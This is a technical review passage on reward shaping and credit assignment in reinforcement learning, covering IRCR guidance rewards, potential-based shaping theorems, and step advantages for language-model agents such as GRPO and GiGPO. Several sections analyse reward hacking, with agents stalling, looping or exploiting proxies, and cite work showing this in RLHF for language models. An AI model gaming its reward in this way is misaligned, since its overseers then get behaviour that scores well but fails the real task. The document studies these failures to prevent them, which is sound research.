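### A constant reward for every step

IRCR's rescaling can create a preference for long episodes even when the task penalises them. Subtracting the lowest return from each guidance reward adds the same constant to every step. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states that this is harmless only if all possible trajectories from any given state have the same length, because the constant then adds the same amount to each policy's total. If lengths differ, longer episodes receive the constant more times. For example, a task that subtracts 1 point per step until the agent reaches a goal rewards speed. If we add 2 points to every step, the agent gains 1 point per step and maximises its total by avoiding the goal.

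Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and has at most 30 steps to reach its dock. It can also crash on its first move, for a return of −10. The table shows the total undiscounted guidance reward for each kind of attempt, assuming that the attempts share no pairs.

| Attempt | Steps | Return | Total of raw guidance | Total after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 5 | −5 | −25 | 5 |
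| Long route | 20 | −20 | −400 | 8 |
| Crash | 1 | −10 | −10 | 0.8 |
| Out of time | 30 | −30 | −900 | 0 |

The agent prefers to crash when trained with raw returns, because every further step would lower its total reward, but it prefers the long route when the returns are rescaled. Neither set of rewards leads it to the short route, and more attempts of the same kinds would not change any number in the table.

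A better repair is to make all episodes effectively the same length. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), on imitation learning, treats the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves, and learns a reward for staying there. If that state gives a reward of rₐ per step, the return from the last real step is r + γrₐ/(1 − γ), where r is that step's own reward. Computing this return directly proved much less stable than letting the critic learn it step by step.

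IRCR could use this idea by continuing to give the agent an episode's rescaled return at every step after the episode ends. An attempt with a rescaled return of g would then have a total discounted reward of g/(1 − γ), whatever its length. The short route in the table would have the highest total, because its g is 1, compared with 0.8 for the crash and 0.4 for the long route. In the first example, both routes return 1, so the agent would gain nothing by stalling or hurrying.

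The reward after an episode ends must not be 0, because an agent trained with IRCR already earns nothing then, and adding zero-reward steps would change nothing. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests adding endless zero-reward steps, but for reward functions learned from human preferences, where the constant added to every reward is otherwise arbitrary.

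### Combining halves of two solutions

A referee of Gangwani and colleagues' paper raised another possible failure, in which the agent combines parts of two valid solutions. Suppose one solution goes through states a, b and c, and the other through a, d and e. The referee asked whether the agent could learn to go from a to b to e, which earns no task reward, because b and e both have high guidance rewards.

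Guidance rewards can mislead the policy if the state doesn't record which solution the agent has started. In this constructed example, the agent first chooses a₁ or a₂ and then a₃ or a₄. Only a₁ followed by a₃ and a₂ followed by a₄ succeed, and the second state is the same after either first choice. The agent's data contain four episodes of each successful pair, one failure with a₁ and a₄, and four failures with a₂ and a₃. The table shows what happens if the agent always takes the action with the highest guidance reward and recomputes the rewards as it goes.

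| Data | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 13 episodes | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | a₁, a₄ (fails) |
| Four more failures of a₁, a₄ | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | a₂, a₃ (fails) |
| One failure of a₂, a₃ | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | All tied |

The actions with the highest averages, a₁ and a₄, always fail together. Four more failures lower both averages to 4/9, so the agent switches to the other combination that always fails. One more failure leaves all four actions tied.

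If the agent breaks ties at random, it now has an even chance of choosing a combination that works. A success would raise that pair's averages to 0.5, and the agent would keep choosing it. After a failure, it would try the other failing combination and reach another tie. The agent therefore escapes by luck rather than through better estimates. More old data would slow the escape. With a hundred times as many episodes in the same proportions, the first switch would take 301 failures instead of four.

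Collecting data with a single policy, which fixes the problem in the two-policy example, doesn't help here. A policy that chooses at random succeeds half the time after any of the four actions, so all four averages approach 0.5 as it collects more data. Least-squares return decomposition has the same problem, because its best fit to such data gives a₃ and a₄ the same reward.

Recording the first choice in the state solves the problem. The guidance reward for a₃ is then 1 after a₁ and 0 after a₂, and for a₄ it is 0 after a₁ and 1 after a₂. But the designer needs to know which earlier choices matter, because recording every past action would give almost every trajectory its own states and leave nothing to average. One sign that the state is missing information is that the combination of actions with the highest guidance reward does worse than the agent's past attempts.

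### Why a positive correlation is not enough

This example also contradicts Gangwani and colleagues' argument that IRCR should improve on past policies because guidance rewards correlate positively with returns. Across the 13 episodes, the correlation between a trajectory's return and its total guidance reward is 0.51. The past attempts succeeded 62% of the time, but the policy that maximises guidance reward never succeeds.

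*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines *reward hacking* as optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions a base policy visits, but ending up with less true reward than the base policy earned. The definition compares rewards at each step instead of over whole trajectories, but the logic is the same. In traffic control, for example, average speed seems a sensible proxy because it correlates with shorter commutes under normal human driving. In the paper's experiments, the correlation broke down under optimisation in all four realistic settings, which were traffic control, pandemic management, blood glucose regulation and training a language model from human feedback.

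As a remedy, they penalise the agent for visiting states and actions in very different proportions from the base policy. They prove that this gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation permits a weaker penalty. Training with the penalty also gave better true reward in all their environments.

IRCR's data come from many policies, which complicates the choice of a base policy. In the example, a₁ occurs in 5 of the 13 episodes and a₃ in 8. A single policy that chose actions at these rates would succeed only 47% of the time, because it couldn't coordinate its second choice with its first. Staying close to the data would therefore not preserve the 62% success rate.

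*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy far worse than the best one, mainly because the optimised policy visits different situations from those in the data. Fluri and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low error guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed level of error, the guarantee fails for some realistic data distributions. Similar problems persist when a penalty keeps the agent close to an earlier policy.

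### Experience that is too narrow

Gangwani and colleagues concede that guidance rewards can mislead and trap the agent when its past trajectories cover too little of the task. Suppose a robot comes to a junction. Turning left leads to a charger worth 3 points. Turning right leads to three more choices between two actions, and the robot gets 10 points if all three are correct and 0 otherwise. In its early attempts, the robot has found only the charger.

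If the robot acts at random a tenth of the time, it turns right in one attempt out of 20. It has no information about the next three choices, so it makes all of them correctly one time in eight, and finds the better charger about once in 160 attempts. With six choices instead of three, it would find that charger about once in 1,280 attempts. If the robot also explores less over time, as agents usually do, it may never find it.

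One success can be enough to make the robot stop choosing the left route. After 160 attempts, it will have turned right about eight times. If one of those eight attempts returns 10, the rescaled averages along the successful route are about 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, rising because fewer failed attempts reached the later steps. They add up to about 1.9, while a left route of the same length now earns 0.3 per step, or 1.2 in total, so the robot switches to the right.

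More data therefore helps only if it includes the right kind of attempt. Thousands of left turns would only confirm that the left charger is worth 3 points. The trap is hard to see in a single run, where the score rises and then settles, but it becomes visible when runs with different random seeds settle at different scores.

### Lucky outcomes

A high return can come from good decisions or from good luck. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) separates the two by treating the environment's randomness as the choices of a second agent, called nature. The return of a trajectory then has three parts: the average return from the starting state, the effects of the agent's actions, and the effects of nature's actions. IRCR instead relies on averaging to cancel out the luck.

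Averaging over all outcomes is safer than learning only from good ones. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) studies models that learn which actions preceded a given return and then choose actions to achieve a requested return. In its gambling example, a third of the trajectories that return 1 took a₁ and two thirds took a₂. If the data contain both actions equally often, a₁ achieves this return only half as often as a₂, but a model conditioned on a return of 1 will choose a₁ a third of the time, even with infinite data. IRCR also includes the returns from when a₁ led to other outcomes, so with enough data its average for a one-step gamble is the true expected return.

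With little data, IRCR's agent can go wrong in the opposite way, by treating a chance difference as real. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) considers two slot-machine arms that succeed with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505. A policy that imitates past successes chooses the better arm only 50.5% of the time and gains 1% of the possible improvement. An agent that maximises guidance always chooses the arm with the higher average, so it gains the full improvement if that arm is the better one. After 100 pulls of each arm, however, the worse arm has the higher average about 44% of the time. The difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 20,000 pulls of each arm. Choosing the worse arm loses little reward here because the arms are nearly equal, and more data will eventually correct the mistake.

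Gangwani and colleagues' store of the best past episodes can bring back the bias towards lucky outcomes. Suppose a gamble gives 10 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing, while a safe action always gives 3. The store contains ten winning gambles, and the buffer of 300 recent episodes contains 20 gambles, two of which won. If the learner samples all episodes in both equally, the gamble's average is 120/30 = 4 points instead of its true value of 1, and the agent prefers it to the safe action.

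As the agent gambles, losses enter the buffer and pull the average down. With more than about 35 gambles in the buffer, the average falls below 3 and the agent returns to the safe action. The old gambles then drop out, the average rises again, and the agent goes back to gambling. Further training never ends this cycle, because no later episode can beat the ten wins in the store. A designer can detect the problem by running the favoured policy many times without learning and comparing its average return with the return the guidance implies.

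### Credit for rewards already earned

IRCR can cause another kind of stalling because it also credits actions for rewards that came before them. Suppose a robot collects 5 points on its second move. It can then leave through an exit for 1 more point, or wander for eight moves and gain nothing more. Leaving gives a return of 6, and wandering gives 5. If the lowest return so far is 0, the guidance reward is 1 for the exit move and 5/6 for each wandering move. At γ = 0.9, the discounted guidance rewards total 4.7 for wandering and 1 for leaving, so the robot wanders.

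The averages are again correct, so more data won't change its preference. Counting only the rewards that follow an action gives every wandering move a score of 0 and makes the exit the better choice. If both options took the same number of moves and all the data came from one policy, the 5 points would raise them equally and do no harm.

### When imprecision does no harm

Many errors in a shaping reward do not affect the final policy. In Gangwani and colleagues' example of a grid with the goal always to the right, rewards in the left half need only discourage the agent from going there. One NeurIPS referee was not sure what it meant for a reward to be imprecise and still discourage bad actions.

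The claim makes sense if we separate two kinds of error. The reward can misrank the tiles on the left against each other, but it must rank all of them below going right. How much error this allows depends on episode length. Suppose γ is 0.99, an episode ends at the goal, and the goal is ten steps away along a route where every step earns 1. The discounted return of that route is 9.6. If the agent can wander on the left indefinitely, an average reward of 0.1 per step there gives a return of 10, so the agent will go left.

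In the 50-by-50 grid, every episode lasts 150 steps, so an agent that reaches the goal early keeps collecting rewards there. The rewards on the left can then be much less precise, provided they stay below those along the good route and at the goal. The claim is reasonable for the grid that Gangwani and colleagues tested, but it doesn't apply to tasks where success ends the episode.

No useful proxy for the task reward can be safe for every possible policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if increasing its expected return can never decrease the expected return under the task reward. The paper proves that, when the agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy that is not equivalent to the task reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. A designer can therefore ask only whether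 the proxy is safe for the policies that training is likely to produce.

For a reward added to the task reward, we can at least limit the damage by limiting its size. If the added reward is never larger than e in either direction, it changes the discounted value of any policy by at most e/(1 − γ). In the worst case, it makes a poor policy look better by this amount and the best policy look worse by the same amount. An agent that perfectly optimises the combined reward can therefore lose at most

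2e/(1 − γ)

of the value it could have had under the task reward. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) proves this bound for any two reward functions that never differ by more than e.

With an added reward of up to e = 0.01 per step and γ = 0.99, the bound on lost return is 2. If success gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, no policy can lose more than 1, so the bound is useless. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the added reward would have to stay below 0.0005 per step, which is probably too small to guide learning. The bound is more useful for short tasks. If every episode ends within ten steps, an added reward of 0.01 per step can reduce the return by at most about 0.19.

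In long tasks, such small rewards can do serious harm. Suppose the robot is one step from a dock worth 1 point, and the shaping reward adds 0.01 to each step of wandering and subtracts 0.01 from docking. At γ = 0.99, wandering forever gives a discounted return of 1 and docking gives 0.99, so the robot never docks and loses the point. IRCR's guidance rewards can differ from the task reward by a whole point per step, which raises the bound to 200. Size alone is also a poor measure of danger, because a potential-based reward can be much larger than this and leave the best policy unchanged.

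## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Averages of past returns can guide an agent without changing its objective if the designer uses them to reward the agent for moving to a more promising state and penalize it for moving back. This differs from rewarding the agent for being in a promising state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a reward of this form never changes which policies are best. However, an implementation can easily violate the theorem's conditions, and the theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning.

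### The theorem and its proof

Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the task reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that the best policies for r + F are exactly the best policies for r, whatever potentials the designer chooses. The proof adds up the discounted shaping rewards along a trajectory from s₀ to s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

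Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to 0 as T grows, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy. The same argument works from any later state, so the optimal Q-values under the shaped reward are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Subtracting Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s doesn't change which action is best.

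Suppose a robot moves from its start, with a potential of 0.5, to a second state with potential x, and then back. With γ = 0.9, the first move earns a shaping reward of 0.9x − 0.5. The second earns 0.45 − x, or 0.405 − 0.9x after discounting. The total is −0.095, whatever x is. If x is 1, the robot earns 0.4 on the way out and loses 0.55, before discounting, on the way back. A robot that loops forever collects −0.095/(1 − 0.81) = −0.5 in shaping rewards, the same as one that goes straight to its dock, so the bicycle would have gained nothing by riding in circles under such a reward.

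In a task that ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to stop. The standard remedy, which Bahrpeyma credits to a 2017 paper by Grześ, is to set the potential of every terminal state to 0. This is easy to get wrong when potentials come from past returns, because terminal states have average returns too. Suppose one exit always gives 0.5 points and another gives 1 point 40% of the time, but the robot has tried the second exit only twice and got the point both times. If the robot uses these averages as fixed potentials, the exits are worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 and 0.4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, so it chooses the worse one. With terminal potentials of 0, they are worth 0.5 and 0.4.

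In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) apply the same rule to episodes cut off after a fixed number of steps.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if the designer assumes nothing about the task's rewards or how the environment responds to actions, only potential-based shaping rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, apart from those that just rescale the task reward. Other shaping rewards can still leave it unchanged in particular tasks.

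### Past returns as potentials

A safe way to use past returns is to define Φ(s) as the average normalised return of past trajectories through s, set Φ to 0 at terminal states, and add F to the task reward. With γ = 0.9, moving from a state with an average of 0.2 to one with an average of 0.6 earns an extra 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.34 points.

This removes the incentive to stall. In the earlier example with a 5-step and a 20-step route to the dock, both routes always succeed, so every state along them has a potential of 1. Each step before the last now earns −0.1 points, and the last earns 1 − 1 = 0. The discounted totals are −0.34 for the short route and −0.86 for the long one, a difference of 0.52, which is the same as under the task reward alone.

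IRCR has no such protection because it replaces the task reward. Its guidance reward r_g can be written as r + F, with F = r_g − r, but no choice of potentials can produce this F. A potential-based F would have the same total on the short and long routes because they begin in the same state, whereas this one adds up to about 3.4 on the short route and about 8.6 on the long route. SASR keeps the task reward, but the term it adds is not a difference of potentials, so the theorem doesn't cover it either.

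The safe version can also give less guidance. In the two-policy example, where old data wrongly favoured a₄ over a₃, both actions start in the same state and end the episode, so they get the same shaping reward. This removes the error, but the agent must then choose between them using the task reward alone.

A designer could instead use IRCR's averages for state-action pairs, with F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). The leftover term is then −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. Suppose two actions are worth 3 and 2 points, with past averages of 2.5 and 0.5. The agent learns values of 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so it picks the worse action. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions.

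When Q-values are stored in a table and each state has a fixed potential, the designer can skip shaping and load the average past returns into the table before training. Bahrpeyma cites a 2003 proof by Wiewiora that starting every Q-value at Φ(s) and learning from the task reward alone has the same effect on behaviour as shaping. This holds for agents that choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state, including those that sometimes act at random.

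### Potentials that change during training

Averages of past returns change as new trajectories arrive. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to changing potentials in 2012. The shaping reward becomes

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

where Φₖ is the version in use when the agent leaves s, and Φₖ₊₁ the version in use when it arrives at s′. The next step must subtract the same Φₖ₊₁(s′), or the two won't cancel. The potentials must also stay bounded, terminal states still need a potential of 0, and the program must know each potential when the agent makes the move.

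Bahrpeyma adds that the theorem applies to a decision problem whose state includes everything the potential depends on. If the potential changes on a fixed schedule, adding a clock to the state is enough. A potential computed from the learner's own experience would require adding that experience to the state, and a guarantee for the enlarged problem doesn't automatically carry over to the original task. A table of past returns largely avoids this difficulty if the program updates it only between episodes, because each episode then has one fixed potential and the original theorem applies.

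The Q-values can still lag behind changes in the potential. Suppose two actions are equally good, and the agent last tried the first when Φ(s) was 0.2 and the second later, when Φ(s) had risen to 0.8. The first action's stored value is 0.6 higher, so the agent tries it again and corrects the error. If the potential has instead fallen from 0.8 to 0.2, the first action's stored value is 0.6 lower, and without exploration the agent may never try it again and correct the error.

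### The replay error

A replay buffer makes it easy to pair the wrong potentials. Suppose all potentials were 0.2 when the agent collected its data and have since risen to 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the shaping reward for a stored step depends on which potentials the program refreshes:

| Departure potential | Arrival potential | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Old, 0.2 | Old, 0.2 | −0.02 |
| Old, 0.2 | New, 0.8 | 0.52 |
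| New, 0.8 | New, 0.8 | −0.08 |

The middle row can arise if the program stores the departure potential with the transition but looks up the arrival potential when it samples the transition. Every step then earns 0.52, even though the potential did not rise during that step. If it had risen, a reward of 0.52 would be correct for that one step, because the next step would subtract the new potential of 0.8. In the faulty buffer, no step subtracts 0.8, so an agent that can keep moving forever would value these rewards at 0.52/(1 − 0.9) = 5.2 points, even in a task where the reward for success is only 1.

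The program can store both potentials with each transition, which preserves the original shaping reward, or recompute both from the current table. Recomputing both satisfies the original theorem for the current potential, but the learner's target changes with every update of the table. Storing both doesn't keep the target steady either, because each batch mixes transitions from different versions of the table. Bahrpeyma suggests either limiting how fast the potential changes or updating it only at intervals and emptying the buffer each time, which wastes data. The review found no controlled study comparing these choices. For an average of past returns, recomputing both is simplest because the program needs only the current table.

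Methods that add up rewards over several steps need the same care, since every step in the sum must have a matching pair. It can also be hard to tell from a paper whether a program does this correctly. For example, a 2026 method learns its potentials from the preferences of a vision-language model and relies on the theorem for changing potentials, but Bahrpeyma could not determine which potentials it recomputes.

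### Potentials from the agent's own value estimates

The ideal potential is V*, the highest return the agent can expect from each state, which Zou and colleagues approximated by training on related tasks. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's current estimate instead:

Φ(s) = η max Q(s, a)

The maximum is over actions, and the constant η sets the strength of the shaping. This method needs no table of returns and changes only one line of an existing program. Like past returns, it gives no guidance while every value is 0.

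Because the reward now depends on the Q-values it trains, errors in the estimates could reinforce themselves and make the estimates diverge. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that a table of Q-values converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). Their proof shows that the potential then converges to ηV*/(1 + η), although the printed theorem omits the η in the numerator. At γ = 0.99, the upper limit on η is only about 0.005, yet the best overall value in their Atari experiments was about 2.

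The limit assumes that each update completely replaces the old value. In a loop of two states with one action each, such updates diverge once η exceeds the limit. But with a learning rate of 0.1 and both states updated together, the same loop stays stable up to an η of about 9. This example helps explain how larger values of η can work, though it doesn't prove anything about neural networks.

The tests covered 40 Atari games and used DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning, with five runs per setting. With the best of six positive values of η for each game, the score improved by more than 10% in 21 games and got worse in six. The median score across games rose from 45% to 60% of the human level. Choosing η from the same runs used to measure these gains makes them look larger than they would be in new runs.

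Faster updates might also explain some of the improvement. Adamczyk and colleagues show that, for simple TD learning of state values, this shaping is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number. The equivalence is less exact for DQN, but all the Atari runs used the same nominal learning rate, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from faster updates.

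### An advice method whose guarantee failed

Many useful signals, including guidance rewards, come as a reward for each action rather than a potential for each state. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method called dynamic potential-based advice for converting any such reward into potential-based form. The agent learns a second set of Q-values, Φ(s, a), for the negative of the advice. It then receives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) as a shaping reward, computed from the latest values of Φ. They claimed that starting Φ at 0 would leave the best policy unchanged.

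Behboudian and colleagues found the mistake in the proof. Adding up the shaping rewards from time t onwards leaves −Φₜ(s, a), which uses the potential at time t rather than the initial one. Starting Φ at 0 therefore helps only with the first action. Once Φ is accurate, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice on average. With guidance rewards as the advice, the agent would train on the task reward plus the unprotected guidance reward, and could stall or loop as before.

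They confirmed this in a grid of two by two tiles, with advice that rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. Averaged over 50 runs, the agent never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. A corrected version, which adds the current Φ(s, a) back before choosing an action, found it.

But with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent without advice. The potentials for advised actions become more negative as the agent learns. Suppose the agent last updated the Q-value of a good action when Φ was −1, so shaping raised that value by 1 point. If Φ is now −3, adding it back makes the action look 2 points worse than it is.

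Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), trains the Q-values on the task reward alone and uses the advice only to choose actions. The agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a), and ξ falls steadily from 1 to 0. The advice can't affect the final policy, provided enough training time remains after ξ reaches 0. PIES learned faster with good advice in a 20-by-20 grid and in a pole-balancing task, and it recovered from bad advice in the small grid. However, Behboudian and colleagues let ξ fall faster for the bad advice than for the good, which a designer can't do without knowing in advance how good the advice is.

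### Taking bonuses back

Generalised reward matching takes a different approach, in which the agent receives a bonus now and pays it back later. It comes from *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, which develops it for exploration bonuses. If Fₜ is the bonus at step t, the agent receives

F′ₜ = Fₜ − the sum of γⁱ⁻ᵗ m(t, i) Fᵢ over all steps i up to t

Here m(t, i) is the share of the bonus from step i that the method deducts at step t. The method must deduct each bonus in full, exactly once, by the end of the episode, and never before the agent receives it. With γ = 0.9, cancelling a bonus of 1 ten steps later takes a deduction of 2.87, which discounting reduces to 1, so the agent gains nothing overall. The paper proves that every reward of this kind is equivalent to a potential-based one.

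The proof also requires that a bonus not depend on what the agent does later in the episode. IRCR's table meets this condition because its guidance rewards come only from earlier episodes, so a designer could add them as bonuses and take them back. A designer could not do this with the neural-network version, because it rewards each step with the return of that step's own episode, which depends on later actions.

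In long episodes, the deductions that cancel earlier bonuses become very large. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps requires a deduction of about 23,000. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge* with a bonus for unfamiliar states. They ran two versions once each with all the deductions made at the end, and the agent never scored a point in either run. Deducting each bonus after one step was the best timing, but it still gave significantly lower scores than the uncorrected bonus.

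ADOPS corrects a bonus only when it would reverse the order of actions. The agent keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. Suppose the policy's average choice in a state is worth 1.0 in task reward and 0.5 in bonuses, for a total of 1.5. One action is worth 0.8 in task reward but has a bonus of 0.6 now and 0.3 later, for a total of 1.7. ADOPS cuts its bonus by slightly more than 0.2, so the action stays below average. If an action is at least average under the task reward but bonuses would push it below average, ADOPS raises its bonus instead.

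Unlike potential-based shaping, this allows total bonuses to depend on the agent's actions. The guarantee assumes accurate value estimates and a learner that never settles on a policy that changing the action in a single state would clearly improve. In a sparse-reward task the estimates are poor at first, so Forbes and colleagues also tested a version that phases the correction in gradually. Only this version beat the uncorrected bonus by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each). The evidence is modest, since it comes from one game and one kind of bonus.

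They also adapted PIES to shrink the bonus to 0 by the middle of training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell sharply as the bonus disappeared, and the score never recovered. Removing the bonus preserved the best policy in theory, but it made the agent's actual policy worse because the agent still needed the bonus to find rewards.

### What the theorems leave out

These theorems compare the best policies with and without shaping. They do not establish how quickly an agent finds a best policy, or how good its policy will be when training stops. Bahrpeyma found only partial results on when shaping speeds up learning.

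A safe potential can slow learning. In the earlier bridge example, crossing returns 10 points and the detour returns 3, but a robot moving at random almost always falls. If its average returns are used as fixed potentials, the first bridge state has a potential of 0.01 and the detour has a potential of 3. Without discounting, the robot therefore gets about 3 points more for choosing the detour than for stepping onto the bridge. It gets the difference back later if it crosses, so the bridge is still better by 7 points, but the robot has to cross often enough to learn this.

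Müller and Kudenko showed how much the starting Q-values matter. In a 25-by-25 grid, they used V* as the potential, so the best actions earned 0 and all others earned less. The agent learned quickly when Q-values started at 0, but when they started at −1 or 1, it did not find the best route within 100,000 steps. With a starting value of −1, a bad action can look better than untried ones once the agent has tried it. With a starting value of 1, even the best action looks worse once tried, so the agent has to try every action, possibly several times.

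A Q-value rises on its first update only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting value. When the potential is based on past returns, even a good step can earn less than this. At γ = 0.9, for example, a step from a state with a potential of 0.8 earns a positive shaping reward only if the next state's potential is above about 0.89. If Q-values start at 0 and the task reward has not yet arrived, a smaller increase in potential gives the action a lower Q-value than an action the agent has never tried.

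Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to shift all nonterminal potentials by a constant. In a task that never ends, this changes every policy's return by the same amount, so in theory the best policy stays the same. But the shift also changes the reward for each step. At γ = 0.99, lowering the potentials by 100 adds 1 point to the reward for every step that doesn't end the episode.

They tested such shifts with DQN on Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill and loses 1 point per step. The agent reliably solved the task only when they added 0 or 1 point per step, and adding 1 worked best, as their analysis predicted. On Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 point for every step it keeps a pole upright, every positive shift led to very poor performance. Each result is an average of ten runs.

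The shift can also cause trouble at the end of an episode, because terminal potentials have to stay at 0. In a grid with a penalty of 1 point per step and γ = 0.95, the shift that cancelled this penalty lowered the other potentials by 20. Ending an episode anywhere then gave a shaping reward of about 20 points, even if the program had only run out of steps. Some runs learned the route to the goal very quickly. Others kept returning to places where earlier episodes had been cut off and did not learn the route within the training time.

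## Step rewards from a language-model agent's own attempts

Developers now train language models on tasks that take many steps, such as searching the web, operating a phone or repairing software, and often score only the result. This is the small robot's credit-assignment problem on a larger scale. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trains agents on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. One episode can take 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Many methods for training such agents have no critic, so they can't use past returns the way IRCR does.

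### One score for the whole attempt

GRPO, the method that learns nothing from a problem when all attempts score the same, samples a group of attempts at one task. It gives every token that the model wrote in attempt i the same advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − the group's mean return) / (the standard deviation of the group's returns)

The update makes each of these tokens more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts succeed, Aᵢ is about 1.73 for tokens in the successful attempts and about −0.58 for tokens in the failed ones.

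Like IRCR, GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit, so a pointless search in a successful attempt gets as much as the decisive one. But IRCR's critic adds up rewards over future steps, while GRPO only uses the advantage to scale the update and never sums it over the attempt. A success in 20 steps therefore doesn't count four times as much as a success in 5, so GRPO avoids the incentive to stall that IRCR can create.

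Length can still have a smaller effect. If the program averages the update over each attempt's tokens, it penalizes each token in a failed attempt of 1,000 tokens only a tenth as much as each token in a failed attempt of 100.

### Comparing actions taken in the same state

Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, looks through a group of attempts for moments when the agent was in the same state, such as the same page of search results. For each visit it computes the discounted return from that step onwards, Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, and compares it with the other visits:

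A_step = (Rₜ − the mean of Rₜ over all visits to this state) / F

The update uses the sum of A_step and the advantage of the whole attempt. F is either the standard deviation or simply 1.

Their example comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop. One attempt opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right item and succeeds. Another clicks through to the next page and fails. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent buys the right item one step after opening it. The returns from the results page are 0.73 for opening the wrong item, 0.90 for opening the right one and 0 for clicking to the next page. With F = 1, the advantages are 0.19, 0.36 and −0.54. The ranking is correct, but opening the wrong item still gets positive credit because the agent recovered. Without discounting, opening either item would get the same advantage.

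GiGPO counts only the rewards that follow an action, as a referee suggested for IRCR. It also uses only attempts by the current policy, which avoids the error from mixing old policies. The table shows average success rates over three runs with F = 1.

| Model size and benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 56.8% | 67.4% |
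| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 66.1% | 75.2% |

The comparison added about half a second to a 363-second training iteration. Success fell when Feng and colleagues removed either the step advantage or the advantage of the whole attempt.

GiGPO needs states that repeat. In ALFWorld more than 65% did, partly because the agent loops early in training. If no state repeats, A_step is always 0 and GiGPO reduces to GRPO. *STAPO* (2026) therefore groups free-text observations by similarity instead of requiring an exact match.

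*Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) points out that two visits can also look alike when the agent has made different progress. Suppose an agent has to put two mugs in a cupboard, and the kitchen looks the same whether or not the first mug is already inside. An attempt that arrives with one mug put away may succeed despite a careless move, while an attempt that arrives with none fails after a good one. The careless move then gets the higher advantage. IRCR could combine halves of two solutions because the same information was missing. HGPO, a later method, also compares visits with similar histories, but longer matching histories leave fewer visits to compare.

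GiGPO did worse than GRPO on long web searches. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on four research benchmarks. GiGPO averaged 26.5 points to GRPO's 29.5 with a 4-billion-parameter model, and 29.7 to 32.5 with a 30-billion-parameter model. A lack of repeated states would explain a tie but not a deficit, so misleading comparisons may have contributed. The deficit could also be due to chance, since *TRACE* doesn't report how much results varied between runs.

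### Conversations that never repeat

In an emotional-support conversation, each reply from the user depends on what the model said before, so attempts diverge from the first turn. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, compare them by turn number instead. A judge model tracks a simulated user's unmet needs as a point with three coordinates, where the origin means that the conversation has met them all. The reward for a reply is the decrease in distance φ from the origin:

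rₜ = φₜ₋₁ − φₜ, with φ = √(x² + y² + z²)

MICA adds up the discounted rewards from turn t onwards to get Rₜ, then normalises it among the attempts that reached the same turn:

A_turn = (Rₜ − μₜ) / σₜ

Here μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation at turn t. MICA also normalises the immediate rewards across all turns of all attempts, then averages the two normalised values to get the final advantage.

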